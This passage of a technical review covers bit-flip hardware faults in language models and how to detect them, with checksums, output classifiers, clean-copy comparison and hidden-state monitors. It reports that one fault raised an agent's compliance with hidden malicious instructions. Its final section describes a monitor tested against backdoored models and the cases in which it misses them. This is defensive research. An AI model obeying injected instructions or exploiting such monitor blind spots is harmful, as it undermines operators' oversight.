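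A corrupted weight can do more damage than a single wrong calculation because the model reuses it for every later token. On a set of programming problems, the three models' average score was 42% without faults, 40% with a wrong calculation while processing the prompt, and 38% with a corrupted weight.

Studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four layers are, and suggest that too few layers follow them to correct errors. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found earlier layers more vulnerable, and Chai and colleagues found a different pattern in each model family. The three groups injected different kinds of fault, so there may be no general rule.

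Studies agree more about which components are sensitive. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both found that the last matrix in each layer's feed-forward block was especially sensitive. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation that follows it. Huang and colleagues note that it compresses a long vector into a shorter one, which concentrates the error. The output layer, which produces the logits, is also sensitive. In the worst case Chai and colleagues measured, a wrong value there changed the text more than 18% of the time, compared with generally under 2% for normalisation layers.

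### Judging the finished text

Concurrent Classifier Error Detection uses a simple second classifier to read all of the first classifier's softmax values. Zhu and colleagues considered extending it to text generation, but they give three practical reasons why it would transfer badly. First, users of closed models can't see the softmax values. Second, a vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, so the second classifier would no longer be simple. Third, the second classifier would have to run at every token, or hundreds of times for one answer. This would also multiply the false alarms. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 1% of tokens at random, a 300-token answer would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

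An alternative, CLED, uses only the finished text. It computes 16 features, including how often words contain a capital letter in the middle, four consonants in a row or the same character three times in a row. Other features measure the frequency of vowels, digits, verbs and nouns. A random forest with 50 trees then predicts whether the text came from a faulty run. If it predicts a fault, the system reruns the model, as in Concurrent Classifier Error Detection.

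Zhu and colleagues tested CLED on T5's summaries and on Chinese-to-English translations by OPUS-MT. For each model, they found 100 bit flips that changed at least one output, and used equal numbers of faulty and fault-free texts.

| Model | Accuracy | Faulty texts missed | False alarms | Time per text, model | Time per text, CLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 93% | 11% | 2% | 453 ms | 11 ms |
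| OPUS-MT | 95% | 9% | 1% | 113 ms | 11 ms |

CLED could catch about 95% of faulty texts, but only by rerunning around 20% of the fault-free ones.

These results are good for such simple features, but this is early work on small models (247 million parameters for T5 and 78 million for OPUS-MT). The texts also seem to have been split at random between training and testing. With only 100 faults per model, most faults would then have produced texts in both groups, and the forest could have learned to recognise the typical output of a particular fault. A fairer test would use texts from faults that were not in the training data.

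CLED probably misses almost all fluent errors. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on grammatical categories accept "I play melon" as readily as "I play basketball". Changing 1998 to 1989 in a summary leaves all 16 features unchanged.

### Faults that produce plausible text

More recent studies suggest that fluent errors are common when faults are few. Wen and colleagues found mostly grammatical text with bad reasoning at low fault rates. In programming tasks, bad logic was the main failure up to a rate of one flipped bit in a billion, but above that rate all the corrupted outputs were malformed text. The change was more gradual in mathematics, where some answers switched language or stopped early.

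For comparison, they give typical error rates of $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ for data-centre memory with error correction, and $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ for on-chip memory. A model with 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so a rate of $10^{-10}$ would flip about 13 of them. At $10^{-12}$, most runs would have no flips. Some of the bad reasoning at the lowest rates may therefore be the models' ordinary mistakes.

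Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often a changed answer is wrong. Many systems save the internal results for a shared opening, such as a company's standing instructions, and reuse them for every request. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit at a time in these saved values for Qwen3-8B, at 30 random positions. The table gives the results for the first fraction bit.

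| Task | Correct answers whose text changed | Changed answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 2.3% |
| Multiple choice with reasoning | 64% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.5% | 59% |

Most changes to a program are harmless because it can be correct in many different forms, but a trivia answer is only a few words long, so changing those words usually changes the answer. Only about 0.3% of correct trivia answers became wrong, but the bit flip affects every request that uses the saved values. Rerunning a request wouldn't help, because it would read the same corrupted values.

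In this experiment, the text tended to change where the two most probable tokens were nearly tied, so a small margin between them helped to predict which answers would change. But on every task except trivia, repeated sampling predicted which answers would become wrong better than the margin did. In trivia, the fault harmed only answers to the 11% of questions that the model sometimes got wrong when sampled without the fault. A method such as semantic entropy would probably flag these questions with or without the fault, so it could warn the user but not reveal that the memory was corrupted. Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the saved values directly instead of monitoring outputs.

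*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) describes the average effect of faults on the next-token distribution as a change in temperature plus a remainder. If faults raised the temperature, they would also raise the entropy, which a softmax monitor can measure. However, the analysis averages over 1,000 random sets of faults for each prefix, and a single fault may have a very different effect.

Agents, which act through software tools, can recover from some faults. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two random bits in one weight of models with 27 to 30 billion parameters. Some agents repeated a single token until they reached the length limit. This failure is easy to detect, and none of these agents completed the task. Of the agents that sent a malformed command to a tool, between 3% and 26% still completed the task,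 depending on the model, because they could read the result and try again.

Other agents wrote fluently and sent valid commands but did the wrong thing, such as misreading a number or changing a transaction without justification. Rubey and colleagues don't report how common these cases were. One fault made an agent more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Such attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same (58%, compared with 56%). A monitor that checked only for a drop in quality would have missed this fault.

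### Checking the arithmetic

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test whether a product is right without repeating the whole multiplication. If $Y = AW$, then adding up each column gives

$$\mathbf{1}^{T}Y = (\mathbf{1}^{T}A)\,W$$

where $\mathbf{1}^{T}$ is a row of ones. Take the following example:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}$$

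1. The checker adds up the columns of $A$, which gives (4, 6).
2. It multiplies this row by $W$, which gives (14, 18).
3. It adds up the columns of the actual result $Y$, which also gives (14, 18).

If a flipped bit turns the 12 in $Y$ into 44, the last sum becomes 50 instead of 18, and the checker raises an alarm.

This version misses a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication. If the 3 in $W$ has become 35, both calculations use the wrong value and give (14, 210). Row sums can catch this error. While the weights are intact, the developer adds up each row of $W$ and saves the sums, 2 and 4. Multiplying $A$ by these sums gives 10 and 22, but the rows of the corrupted $Y$ add up to 74 and 150.

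Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so a checker needs a tolerance. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) sets it to $10^{-6}$ for a checker built into the hardware that computes attention. Such a checker can miss a fault if errors in the result and the checksum cancel out. It can also raise a false alarm if a fault hits the checker itself, though this is less likely because the checker stores much less data.

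Xie and colleagues designed ReaLM to avoid repairing harmless errors. It is for chips that run at low voltage to save energy and occasionally miscalculate as a result. ReaLM compares the column sums and adds up the differences. It uses this total to calculate how large an error must be to matter, then counts the columns with errors above that size. It repeats the multiplication at normal voltage only if there are too many such columns.

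In simulations, one component of a 1.3-billion-parameter model ran at 0.72 volts instead of 0.9. Without protection, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by 18.54, meaning it predicted the text much less well. With ReaLM, perplexity rose by only 0.29. The checking circuits added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use, and ReaLM saved 23% energy compared with earlier methods. For the components most sensitive to faults, the saving was only about 3%, because ReaLM can safely ignore few errors there. ReaLM relies on error-correcting memory to protect the stored weights.

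A developer can also protect only part of the model. Huang and colleagues estimate that checksums on the most sensitive matrices, which make up about 31% of the matrix computation, would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults. They also tried computing the first token twice and starting again if the two results differed. This caught 82% of the harmful faults that occurred up to the first token and delayed that token by 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the saved results from the prompt, so both attempts produced the same wrong token.

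### Comparing with a clean copy

If an operator has an intact copy of the model, comparing it with the faulty one can show where the fault is. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. They give both models the same inputs and compare the hidden states after each layer. The first layer where they differ by more than ordinary numerical noise is the suspect.
2. Within that layer, they compare the outputs of the attention part and the feed-forward part.
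3. They compute a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, for each block of weights in the suspect part, and compare it with the hash from the clean copy.
4. Where the hashes differ, they compare the individual weights and bits.

In one example, this needed about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. The method located the fault at every site tested in two Llama models, and replacing the damaged weights restored their accuracy completely.

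Another version works without a clean copy. It makes each layer's contribution slightly larger or smaller and measures how much the model's loss changes on questions with known answers. A damaged layer has an unusually large effect. This version also identified the damaged layer in every test and raised no false alarms on an intact 3-billion-parameter model. In the same model, one flip had reduced accuracy from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the damaged layer raised it to 51%.

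These tests covered only four layers in each model, and Karamat and colleagues chose flips because they would do great damage. An accuracy of 3.2% on four-option questions is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which an operator would notice without a special tool. BitFlipScope is therefore useful for finding and repairing a fault once someone suspects one. Its success in these tests is only weak evidence that it would work on the subtle flips that Yamamoto and Matsuura studied.

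### Comparing with normal behaviour

Checksums and clean copies show exactly what the computation should have been. A looser approach records how a model's hidden states usually change from layer to layer and looks for departures from this pattern. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) does this at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Unlike the layer-change signal for hallucinations described earlier, this method uses every layer and learns what is normal from 200 ordinary examples.

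For each layer, they compute the change in the hidden state, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell+1} - \mathbf{h}_\ell$, and score how unusual it is:

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell - \boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}_\ell} \right\rVert$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell$ and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in $\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell$ over the ordinary examples. Suppose one of these numbers averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A value of 0.60 is ten standard deviations from the mean and raises the score a lot, but it would barely raise the score if the standard deviation were 0.5. The method then combines all the layers' scores, accounting for which layers tend to vary together, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

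Min and colleagues tested this on manipulated models and prompts, not on hardware faults. In the main test, the models had backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase or writing style. The monitor let through 0.7% to 4.2% of these attacks on average, depending on the model. It also blocked 12% to 16% of harmless prompts, but slowed the model by less than 0.1%.

The method might also detect a corrupted weight, since an abnormal value in one layer should disturb the changes in later ones. But it would miss a fault that occurs after the model has read the prompt, and its high rate of false alarms would be a serious problem because faults are so rare. The 200 examples must come from a model that is working normally. The averages above leave out two backdoored models that showed the hidden behaviour even on ordinary prompts. The monitor missed about 77% of attacks on those models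 because it had learned to treat their abnormal behaviour as normal. Similarly, it could miss a weight that was already corrupted when the operator recorded the examples.
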